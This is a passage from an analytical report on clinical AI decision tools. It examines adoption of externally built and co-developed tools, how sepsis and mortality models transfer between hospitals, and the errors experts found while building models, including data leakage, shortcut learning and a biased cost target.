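The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could change nothing, and by 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could move its predictions by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. A limit of 2 percentiles worked nearly as well as a limit of 10, although it gave people almost no control over a model that was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. People didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed, and those with a limit of 2 moved the predictions by 1.3 percentiles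 on average. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were happier with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again after they had seen its errors.

None of these people helped build the model. A company could therefore get much of the same effect by letting users make small adjustments to a finished product, without consulting anyone first. This weakens the argument that staff use co-developed tools because they feel a sense of ownership. Co-development also carries the risk that staff feel involved even when they can make only trivial changes.

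The experiments apply only partly to hospitals. The participants were students and online workers with a few dollars at stake, and most had to decide once, for all their predictions, whether to rely on the model. Clinicians who receive an alert from AI Consult or TREWS decide case by case and can always disagree. This gives them more control than even the participants with the widest limits, so a lack of control can't explain why Penda's clinicians ignored red alerts in February.

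### Outside tools that spread quickly

Clinicians have adopted some externally delivered tools faster than any co-developed one. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, had 355 monthly users in the United States in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports these figures from a study in *JAMA*, which covered 950,000 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who had asked about 270 million questions. Anupam Jena, who led the study, contrasted this growth with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government stepped in. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, 90% of users return from one month to the next. The article also notes that three of the *JAMA* study's authors work for the company. Counting users, however, leaves less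 room for judgement than testing accuracy.

AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the record, have also spread. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 doctors reported using AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Most of that use was for documentation and summaries. Almost 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a later survey that also found a surge in use during 2026, though many of the doctors doubted the tools' accuracy.

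These numbers count monthly users, so they include a doctor who asks OpenEvidence one question in June, while Penda measured the share of visits in which clinicians used its tool. Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who care for patients on hospital wards, and found that two-thirds had taken up AI without any oversight from their institution. But most of them used it in fewer than a quarter of their encounters with patients. Clinicians used the first version of AI Consult much more often, in 60% of visits, though Penda considered that too low and replaced it. The comparison is inexact because the hospitalists estimated their own use, while Penda reported on a tool built into its records. Still, it shows that an outside tool can be extremely popular and play no part in most visits.

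Part of the popularity has little to do with how the tools were designed. A doctor can start using OpenEvidence without waiting for a hospital to buy it. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) explains that licensed clinicians need only their identification number to sign up, and that advertising by drug and device companies pays for the service. Pennic (2026) reports in the trade publication HIT Consultant that the company now offers to connect it to any hospital's electronic records without a licence or integration fee. A co-developed tool at one hospital can't match that reach, however good it is.

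The popular outside tools share some features with the second AI Consult. They take little extra effort and fit into work that clinicians already do. A scribe produces a note that the clinician would otherwise type, and the clinician can correct it before signing, the kind of control that Dietvorst and colleagues tested. The tools' makers also learn from users, either through partnerships like the one at Houston Methodist or by seeing what hundreds of thousands of people ask and where they give up.

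Scribes also have the advantage of benefiting the person who uses them. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that clinicians at Jefferson, a hospital system based in Philadelphia, finished their records up to 39% faster with an AI scribe and cut their after-hours work by up to 16.6%. Those are Jefferson's best results, and other places have seen smaller gains. Adrian Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which scribes saved only a modest amount of time and made notes longer. With AI Consult, by contrast, the clinician spends longer on the visit so that the patient may get better care, which probably explains much of why Penda had to coach its staff when scribe companies don't.

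OpenEvidence also has an easier task because its users already know they have a question. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis won't think to ask, so only a tool that gives unprompted warnings can help. Clinicians will tolerate such a tool only if its warnings are well timed and right often enough, and both depend on the details of local work that Penda spent months adjusting. If co-development raises use anywhere, it is most likely to do so with these warnings. No study has yet compared, in the same clinics, a co-developed warning with one developed outside.

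## Whether a tool stays accurate when it moves to a new hospital

Clinicians will put up with a tool's warnings only if enough of them are right, and a tool that does well at one hospital may be wrong much more often at the next. The patients may differ, the hospitals may record data or define the outcome differently, and the model may have learned from what doctors at the first hospital already suspected.

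Patients differ even between services of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services of a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect smaller numbers of patients in intensive care, which make links harder to detect. A hospital's patients can also change over time. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients.

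A tool's accuracy also depends on hospital routines. Epic's revised model needs a blood count before its first-hour scores are reliable, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan had no usable score, compared with 10% at Emory. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how consistently they can draw and process the blood within an hour. Routines can also affect how the outcome is recorded. If a model is trained to predict which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis, its accuracy will fall wherever billing staff follow different practices.

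Doctors' suspicions are harder to spot in the data. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, only for patients who look very ill. A model trained there will treat the order as a strong sign of sepsis. At a hospital that orders cultures for nearly every fever, the same model will raise far too many alarms.

### Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organizations. Michigan Medicine was not one of them. In 2021, its researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

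The model therefore caught 843 of the 2,552 cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct and 6,128 were false. That is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%, or about eight alerts for each true case. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients without the model's help, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

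The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63 in the test, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's information sheet. Epic disputed the test in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team but not ward doctors. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

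The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and would then have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. Tuning might have helped, though nobody tested that at Michigan.

The disagreement over definitions is more serious. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria based on those of two federal agencies, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. A model could do well on Epic's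 definition and badly on Michigan's. Hospitals answer to the federal agencies for their sepsis care, so a model that did well only on Epic's definition was not much use to them.

Other tests of Epic's sepsis model have produced results similar to Michigan's. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review by Northwell Health researchers of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model averaged an AUROC of 0.65, and none of the tools averaged more than 0.79. Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. It had begun work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, a few months before the Michigan results came out.

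### A model that relied on doctors' suspicions

In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the first model's accuracy came from doctors' own actions. They used 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score, but varied which scores counted. Their signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which often builds up in the blood in sepsis.

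| Scores that counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looked excellent when it could use everything that happened during the stay, but it did no better than guessing before doctors had acted. This matters because in 85% of the sepsis stays, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

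The fall doesn't come entirely from the model picking up on clinicians' suspicion, because the record contains fewer test results early in a stay and almost any model would do worse then. But blood cultures seem to have mattered a good deal, since the AUROC was 0.53 when only scores from before the culture order counted and 0.61 when only those from before the fluids order did. Jenna Wiens, the computer scientist who led the work, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

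Duke's model uses the same kinds of input. Epic seems to have largely fixed the problem in its revised version. When Wong and colleagues counted only the revised model's scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC range across their four health systems fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

### Hospitals with sicker patients

The first Epic model also did better at some hospitals than at others. Researchers compared its performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. A cancer patient, for example, may have a fast pulse and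 abnormal blood counts without any infection.

Duke's Sepsis Watch provides the best evidence that a sepsis model can work well in a new place. Valan and colleagues took the model, which Duke had trained on its records from 2014 and 2015, and ran it on 205,005 emergency visits to Summa Health in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four Summa sites. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint of the study, reports an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.94 at Duke, so the model did at least as well at Summa as at Duke.

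The table shows these results alongside those of Epic's revised model. Within each group, sites are listed from the lowest share of patients with sepsis to the highest.

| Model and site | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch, Summa's Green emergency department | 1.0% | 0.960 | 16% |
| Sepsis Watch, Summa's Wadsworth emergency department | 1.9% | 0.928 | 20% |
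| Sepsis Watch, Summa's Barberton hospital | 3.7% | 0.906 | 23% |
| Sepsis Watch, Summa's Akron City hospital | 3.8% | 0.919 | 24% |
| Epic's revised model, MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 20% |
| Epic's revised model, Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 25% |
| Epic's revised model, Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Epic's revised model, Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 26% |

Both models generally ranked patients best where sepsis was rare. Sepsis Watch had its highest AUROC at Green, an emergency department with no hospital attached, but also its lowest PPV, because so few patients there had sepsis. Part of the model's success in Ohio may therefore come from an easier mix of patients. Still, its AUROC was 0.919 at Akron City, a large acute hospital, which is a good result for a model developed on patients from another state several years earlier.

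The test's design also probably made the model look better than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture, so a case that nobody suspected counted as a false alarm or not at all. Valan and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and looked only at the first 36 hours of each visit. Unlike Kamran and colleagues, they did not check how the model performed before doctors had ordered anything. All but one of the researchers worked at Duke or at the company Cohere Med.

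A hospital manager would also want to know the workload. At Akron City, a threshold of 0.6 produced 29 alerts a day, one in five of them right, and caught 84% of sepsis cases about four hours ahead. A threshold of 0.1 produced 147 alerts a day, and only 2% were right. (The preprint elsewhere gives seven alerts a day for a threshold close to 0.6. That can't be correct, because Akron City had about six sepsis cases a day and seven alerts would have found only one or two.) Twenty-nine alerts a day is well within what Duke thought one nurse could handle, but Summa would have to provide that nurse. Because the study used old records, it shows that the scores remained accurate in Ohio, but not that the whole programme would work there.

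### Training a supplier's model on local records

If differences between hospitals make a model less accurate, retraining it on each hospital's patients might solve the problem. Epic's revised model allows this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), by Sayon Dutta and colleagues, reports the results of trying it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area and beyond. Epic chose the type of model and its inputs. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023. They then ran it in shadow mode on 198,494 encounters in 2024.

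The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis used in training. But at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it would have flagged about a fifth of everyone who came in. Only 11.4% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess an average of 8.7 patients to find each true case. Fewer than half of the alerts were correct, however high the team set the threshold.

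These figures are surprisingly similar to those from Michigan in 2021, when 12% of alerts were right and the model flagged 18% of stays. But the old model caught 33% of sepsis cases, while the locally trained one caught 82% in a population where sepsis was less than half as common. The new model was clearly better at finding sepsis, even allowing for the different patients and definitions. It still produced many false alarms because only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, which local training can't change.

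It is unclear how much local training helps, since Wong and colleagues also tested only tuned versions of the model. A hospital could find out by running a tuned and an untuned version in shadow mode on the same patients.

### Why AUROCs from different studies cannot be ranked

A sepsis tool's measured accuracy depends on how a study defines sepsis, so the published figures don't show that Sepsis Watch is the most accurate tool. In the Boston study, Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same patients against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 on Sepsis-3, 0.94 on a definition based on a Medicare quality measure, and 0.85 on one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The gap between the highest and lowest AUROC was almost as wide as the range across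 the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

A higher AUROC also did not mean more useful alerts. The Medicare-based definition of sepsis gave the highest AUROC, but at its best-balanced threshold only 6.8% of alerts were correct. It counted the fewest patients as septic of the three definitions, so more alerts counted as false.

The choice of patients matters just as much. More than two-thirds of the encounters in Boston were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC on Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. A developer could therefore report a higher AUROC by including everyone who came to the emergency department.

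A model that accurately predicts an agreed definition of sepsis may still alert too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The typical correct alert in Boston came 3.4 hours before the patient met it. The study used only eight cases, all chosen because they were sepsis, so doctors on a busy ward might well be slower. But the comparison suggests that even accurate alerts can come after an attentive doctor would have started treatment.

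The safe way to compare two tools is to run them on the same patients, with the same definition and the same time cut-off. Valan and colleagues could not compare Sepsis Watch with Epic's model this way because they did not have access to Epic's model.

### A supplier's model against a local one at Stanford

Stanford's cancer clinics provide a rare comparison between a vendor's model and one built in-house. Epic sells the End of Life Care Index, which estimates an adult's risk of dying within a year so that staff can talk to patients about their wishes in time. Stanford had built its own model for people with cancer and had used it since 2020. Clinicians noticed that some of Epic's scores for their patients seemed wrong. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested both models on outpatients whose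 cancer had spread. Of the 1,283 patients whose one-year survival was known, 297 had died within the year.

Epic's score had an AUROC of 0.73, well below the 0.86 that the company had reported for cancer patients. Stanford's local model reached 0.82. Epic's score flagged 484 patients as high-risk, of whom 38% died within the year. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold for Stanford's model to flag 484 patients too, and reported a PPV of 65%. That figure must be a mistake, since 65% of 484 is 315, which is more than the number of patients who died. The paper also reports that Stanford's model caught 75% of the deaths, or about 223 patients, which implies a PPV of about 46%, still better than Epic's 38% but by a much smaller margin than reported.

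The comparison favored Stanford's model in several ways. Epic had designed its score for all adults, of whom about 1.5% died within a year, while Stanford had trained its model on 15,410 patients with metastatic cancer, mostly from the same clinics. Stanford's model used 4,279 variables, including phrases from doctors' notes. Epic's used only structured data, such as blood tests and diagnoses, and left out cancer stage because hospitals don't record it reliably in that form. Epic warned in its documentation that the score might work less well for cancer patients for this reason. The drop from 0.86 to 0.73 may also be partly due to the choice of patients, who all had advanced cancer and were therefore harder to rank than a mix of people with early and late disease.

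The researchers had built one of the two models, so they had an interest in the result. Epic had a slight advantage because its scores were up to six days more recent. On balance, the study shows that a specialised local model beat a general one at the job Stanford had designed it for. It can't show whether clinicians' involvement made the difference, since an outside company with the same records and narrow target might have done equally well.

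Stanford's model would probably be less accurate at another hospital. For 806 of the 1,399 patients in the full study, one of the model's five strongest signs of a shorter life was the phrase "total by", which Stanford's doctors sometimes use when they add up the sizes of tumours. That sign would disappear at a hospital where doctors word their reports differently. The model also drew on clinicians' judgement, much as Epic's first sepsis model did. It treated a record that the patient had discussed end-of-life care as a sign of early death, which is sensible for prediction but not much help in deciding who still needs that discussion.

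### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known example of expert knowledge that transferred poorly to other hospitals. From 2012, cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the software to recommend treatments by showing it what they would do in particular cases. They had more influence over the tool than most clinicians in the projects that later researchers called co-design. IBM then sold it to hospitals in countries such as India, South Korea and Thailand, whose doctors had played no part in the training.

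In *IBM pitched its Watson supercomputer as a revolution in cancer care* (2017), Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported for the health news site STAT that doctors outside the United States complained that Watson's advice favoured American patients and treatments. A Danish hospital gave up on the software after finding that its own doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. The following year, the reporters obtained internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations. According to the documents, the specialists had trained the software largely on invented patients, and only a few doctors had supplied the answers for each type of cancer.

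Other hospitals found much closer agreement for some cancers. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), Somashekhar and colleagues compared the software with a panel of specialists at an Indian hospital on 638 cases of breast cancer. The panel and Watson agreed in 93% of cases, but that figure was calculated after the panel had reviewed the cases where they first differed, and it counted any treatment that Watson listed as worth considering. Several of the researchers worked for IBM. At a Chinese hospital, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer. They attributed the differences mainly to how common each cancer is in China and which drugs doctors there use.

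None of these studies followed patients to see whose advice was better, so agreement between the doctors and the tool doesn't establish that the tool was accurate. The Danish doctors may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed with the advice from New York, and a hospital that adopts an outside tool may want it to correct such mistakes. But some of the disagreement had nothing to do with who was right, because the best treatment in New York can't help a patient whose hospital doesn't stock the drug or whose insurer won't pay for it.

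The hospitals that bought Watson got it from outside, however closely the New York specialists had worked on it. Sepsis Watch was also moved, from Duke to Ohio, and stayed accurate. One likely reason is that it relies heavily on measurements such as blood pressure, which mean much the same in both places, whereas Watson had learned the treatment preferences of a small group of colleagues.

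## Errors that experts find while a tool is being built

Some of the faults that make a model fail in a new hospital exist while a team is still building it, and someone who knows the patients may recognise them in what the model has learned. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) kept an unusually full record of such faults while making two prediction models with HACHI, a method that divides the work between an AI agent and a clinical team.

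*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a language model that reads doctors' and nurses' notes and picks out key phrases. A simple statistical model finds the phrases most closely linked to the outcome, and the agent turns them into yes/no questions, such as whether the note mentions a headache. The agent then answers each question for every patient and tests whether replacing an old question with a new one improves the predictions. This produces a short list of questions that a doctor could answer at the bedside without AI, each with a weight that raises or lowers the predicted risk.

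After each round, the team studies the questions, their weights, the agent's answers for individual patients and the cases the model got wrong. Clinicians and data scientists meet to discuss what looks odd, and the data scientists turn the comments into new instructions or code. This review took one to two hours a round, excluding the time spent collecting the data and writing the software.

### Four rounds on children's head injuries

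When a child comes to an emergency department after a blow to the head, the doctor has to decide whether to order a CT scan. The scan can reveal a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer. Many doctors use the PECARN rule, a checklist of warning signs that misses very few injuries but flags many uninjured children. The UCSF team, a paediatric emergency clinician, an analyst of emergency data and three data scientists, wanted a five-question model that would do better than the PECARN rule. They used the records of 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without one from two campuses, Oakland and Mission Bay.

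The first model had an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of the questions it used was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn about a bleed from a scan, and the model was supposed to help them decide whether to scan. The team had tried to prevent this kind of data leakage by filtering out notes written after the scan. But many of the children had come from another emergency department already diagnosed, so even their first notes at UCSF could contain the diagnosis. The team removed everyone who already had scan results, which left 304 of the 400 injured children.

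A child who comes straight from the playground has no scan results, so the answer to the question about a bleed would usually be "no", even if the injury was serious. The model would have been least reliable for the children it was meant to help. This problem was hard to detect from the AUROC, which was still 0.90 in the next round, after the team removed the leak.

The first model also included a question about whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of how alert a patient is. The question didn't cover whether the score was abnormal, so the model had learned something about how staff write notes. Perhaps they record the score more often when they are worried. The team told the agent to use only questions about the patient.

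In the second model, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, which made no clinical sense. The data scientists changed the selection step to accept a question only if its weight matched the direction that the language model predicted on medical grounds. Being free of seizures had similarly raised the predicted risk in the first model, but the feedback that Feng and colleagues list for that round doesn't mention it.

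This correction rejects every weight that points in an unexpected direction, whether the data are misleading, two questions overlap, or the weight is right. It also relies on the language model's medical opinion instead of the clinician's. If the notes contained a real discovery that contradicted accepted opinion, the method would probably discard it before the team saw it.

The third model's questions all looked sensible, and its AUROC was again 0.90. The team then checked each campus separately and found an AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland had supplied three-quarters of the patients. It is a trauma centre that other hospitals send serious cases to, and loss of consciousness was a strong sign of brain injury there. At Mission Bay, which sees a broader mix of children, it was a much weaker sign. The team retrained the model so that the two campuses counted equally.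 The weight on loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, and the AUROC at Mission Bay rose to 0.80 while Oakland's stayed at 0.93.

One of the final five questions in the head injury model was whether the child had experienced head trauma. When the team read the agent's answers, it found that in about 5% of cases nobody knew whether the child had hit their head, for example because someone had abandoned the child. A reviewer who saw only the question might have deleted it as pointless, though its weight was so small that the model would have been only slightly worse without it.

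The overall AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92, but false alarms seem to have fallen considerably. With the threshold set to catch about 90% of brain injuries, the first model wrongly flagged 52% of the uninjured children and the last one 19%. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap widely, so the true improvement could be much smaller. At that threshold, the models also miss about one injured child in ten, which is probably too many for a tool that decides who gets a scan.

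### A kidney model that ignored the operation

The second HACHI model predicts whether an adult will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the week after general surgery. The first version had an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. All its questions were about the patient because the default instructions limited the agent to patient characteristics, but the type of operation often affects the risk more. The AUROC rose to 0.70 after the team added surgery to the instructions, along with examples of risk factors from its clinician, an anaesthetist.

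The team then worried that doctors might disagree on some of the questions, such as whether an operation was "high-risk". It told the agent to add examples, such as expected blood loss above 500 millilitres, and to consider the patient's medications. That raised the AUROC to 0.73. On patients from later months, however, the three versions scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the last round did not improve performance on those patients. Clearer questions may still be useful, but Feng and colleagues don't report testing whether doctors agreed more often on the new wording.

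### Who could have found each fault

Feng and colleagues mostly credit the team as a whole, so readers can't tell whether a clinician or a data scientist spotted each fault first. The table therefore sorts the faults by the kind of knowledge each step required.

| Fault | Needed to notice it | Needed to explain or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A question about brain bleeds gave away the scan result | Clinical knowledge | Both: a search of the records traced it to transferred patients |
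| A question about coma scores picked up how staff write notes | Either | New instructions to the agent |
| A normal coma score raised the risk | Clinical knowledge | Statistical change to the selection step |
| The model did much worse at one campus | Statistical checking | Both: clinicians know which children go where, and data scientists can reweight the data |
| The kidney model ignored the type of surgery | Clinical knowledge | Clinical knowledge |
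| Doctors might answer the kidney questions differently | Clinical knowledge | Clinical knowledge, with a statistical test of agreement |

Clinical knowledge was the quickest way to notice most of these faults, but not always the only way. A statistician who compared transferred children with the rest would probably have seen that the question about bleeds was useful mainly for the transferred ones. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the HACHI team, suggests that the team might have caught the leak sooner if everyone had been able to see when each note was written. Staff had extracted the data by hand at an earlier stage, which HACHI does not display.

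Experts can only object to what they can see, and the steps that prepare the data are usually hidden in code. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a second system, Tempo, which uses a short, readable language for requests to a hospital's records, so that a clinician can check which events a model will count and over what period. AI models were also 2.5 times as likely to write a correct request in this language as in SQL, the standard database language. But a readable request can still leave out a relevant part of the record, and a clinician may not notice the omission.

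Sivaraman and colleagues also argue that no purely automated system would have reweighted the two campuses, because the decision came from a belief in fairness. That seems too strong, since a program could routinely compare sites and weight them equally by default. People would still have to decide whether to accept worse predictions at one hospital to improve them at another, but the UCSF team didn't face that choice because reweighting didn't make predictions worse at Oakland.

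### What the UCSF results leave open

Feng and colleagues tested their own method at their own institution, using old records. They did not compare their team with one that had no clinicians. The first round gives some idea of what the agent does alone, but the later improvements reflect both the clinicians' advice and the data scientists' extra work. Data scientists alone would also have revised a model that scored 0.60, and they might have found some of the same faults.

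The closest thing to a comparison is a model built from an unrefined list of risk factors. For head injuries, Feng and colleagues combined factors from earlier research with suggestions from OpenEvidence, which stood in for a clinical expert. That model had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.91 for the final HACHI model. For kidney injury, a model built from OpenEvidence's list had an AUROC of 0.70 on the original patients and 0.67 on the later ones, against 0.76 for the final HACHI model on the later patients. Repeated review therefore seems to have helped, more clearly for kidney injury, but a human expert might have written a better list.

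The improvement at Mission Bay is also less certain than it looks. Only about a quarter of the children came from there, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.80 is based on a small group. The team changed the model to improve the results after seeing them, and it reports no later test on new children. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of expert involvement is still hard to measure. One way to measure it would be to plant known errors in a set of records and count whether teams with clinicians find more of them than teams without.

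Other projects may also find it hard to get a few hours of expert review. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), which followed a team building a specialised chatbot, notes that experts can give detailed feedback but that their time is expensive and often limited. Kothari, Vossler and colleagues discuss the same problem in *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, which is about a public hospital in San Francisco where the developers didn't know the local conditions and the people who did had little time.

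### Asthma and the pneumonia model

The best-known example of an error found during development comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another model trained on the same patients produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

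Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a model that used this pattern to decide on admissions could have sent them home. The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but it couldn't tell what else the network had learned. It used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern but let the team change the weight for asthma by hand.

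Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, writes that the people building the models, rather than the doctors, noticed the asthma rule and asked the doctors about it at the next meeting. "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule," he adds. The doctors explained that the rule reflected good treatment. This changed what the team had to do, because cleaning the data could have fixed a recording error but could not remove an effect of treatment.

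Caruana and colleagues later applied a new kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it showed that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients got care sooner too. Caruana believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. The 1990s team had feared there were more such patterns, but its rule-based model had no rule about chest pain, so nobody could see this one and use medical knowledge to identify it as an error.

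A reviewer also needs to know what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths would want to keep the asthma pattern because it makes the forecast more accurate. A developer who doesn't know how a hospital will use the score can't tell whether the pattern is a fault, which is a reason to involve users. Users can also explain patterns that come from local rules. Caruana (2022) warns that sudden jumps in risk at round numbers almost always reflect human decisions or policies. A statistician who sees such a jump on a graph is less likely than a member of staff to know about the policy behind it.

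### COVID-19 models built in a hurry

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that would diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Michael Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 of these studies, of which 62 passed their screening. They judged none of the 62 models to be of potential clinical use, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*. Several sets of training data combined scans of adults with COVID-19 and scans of children without it. A model could do well on this data by telling adults from children, a problem that a radiologist would have seen immediately after opening a few of the files.

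The reviewers named the lack of radiologists and other clinicians as a widespread flaw. But a competent statistician with no medical knowledge should catch many of the other faults they found. Some teams had tested a model on the data they had used to train it, while others had too few images or did not specify where the images came from. Clinicians' help would not have been enough on its own, since all 62 models failed, including any that had it.

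Standard statistical tests can also miss this kind of error. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built in the usual way at the time got most of their performance from shortcuts, features that differed between the two sets of images but had nothing to do with the disease. Some shortcuts also worked on images from outside sources, so a model could pass external validation for the wrong reason. Researchers could discover this only by examining which parts of the image the model relied on.

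### A wrong target that experts accepted

The errors described so far looked odd to somebody with the right knowledge, but an error is much harder to find when it looks normal to everyone in the field. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

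The software's maker had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much help the patient would need. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

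Testing the software against its own target would not have revealed the bias, because patients with the same score went on to have similar costs whatever their race. Cost also seemed a reasonable target, since sicker patients generally cost more and one aim of the programmes was to save money. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed similar algorithms, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used ones, it judged them on how well they predicted costs. The mistake therefore can't be blamed on a supplier's ignorance of medicine.

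Doctors who knew the patients did little to correct the bias. They could look at information from the records of patients with moderately high scores and decide whether to enrol them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

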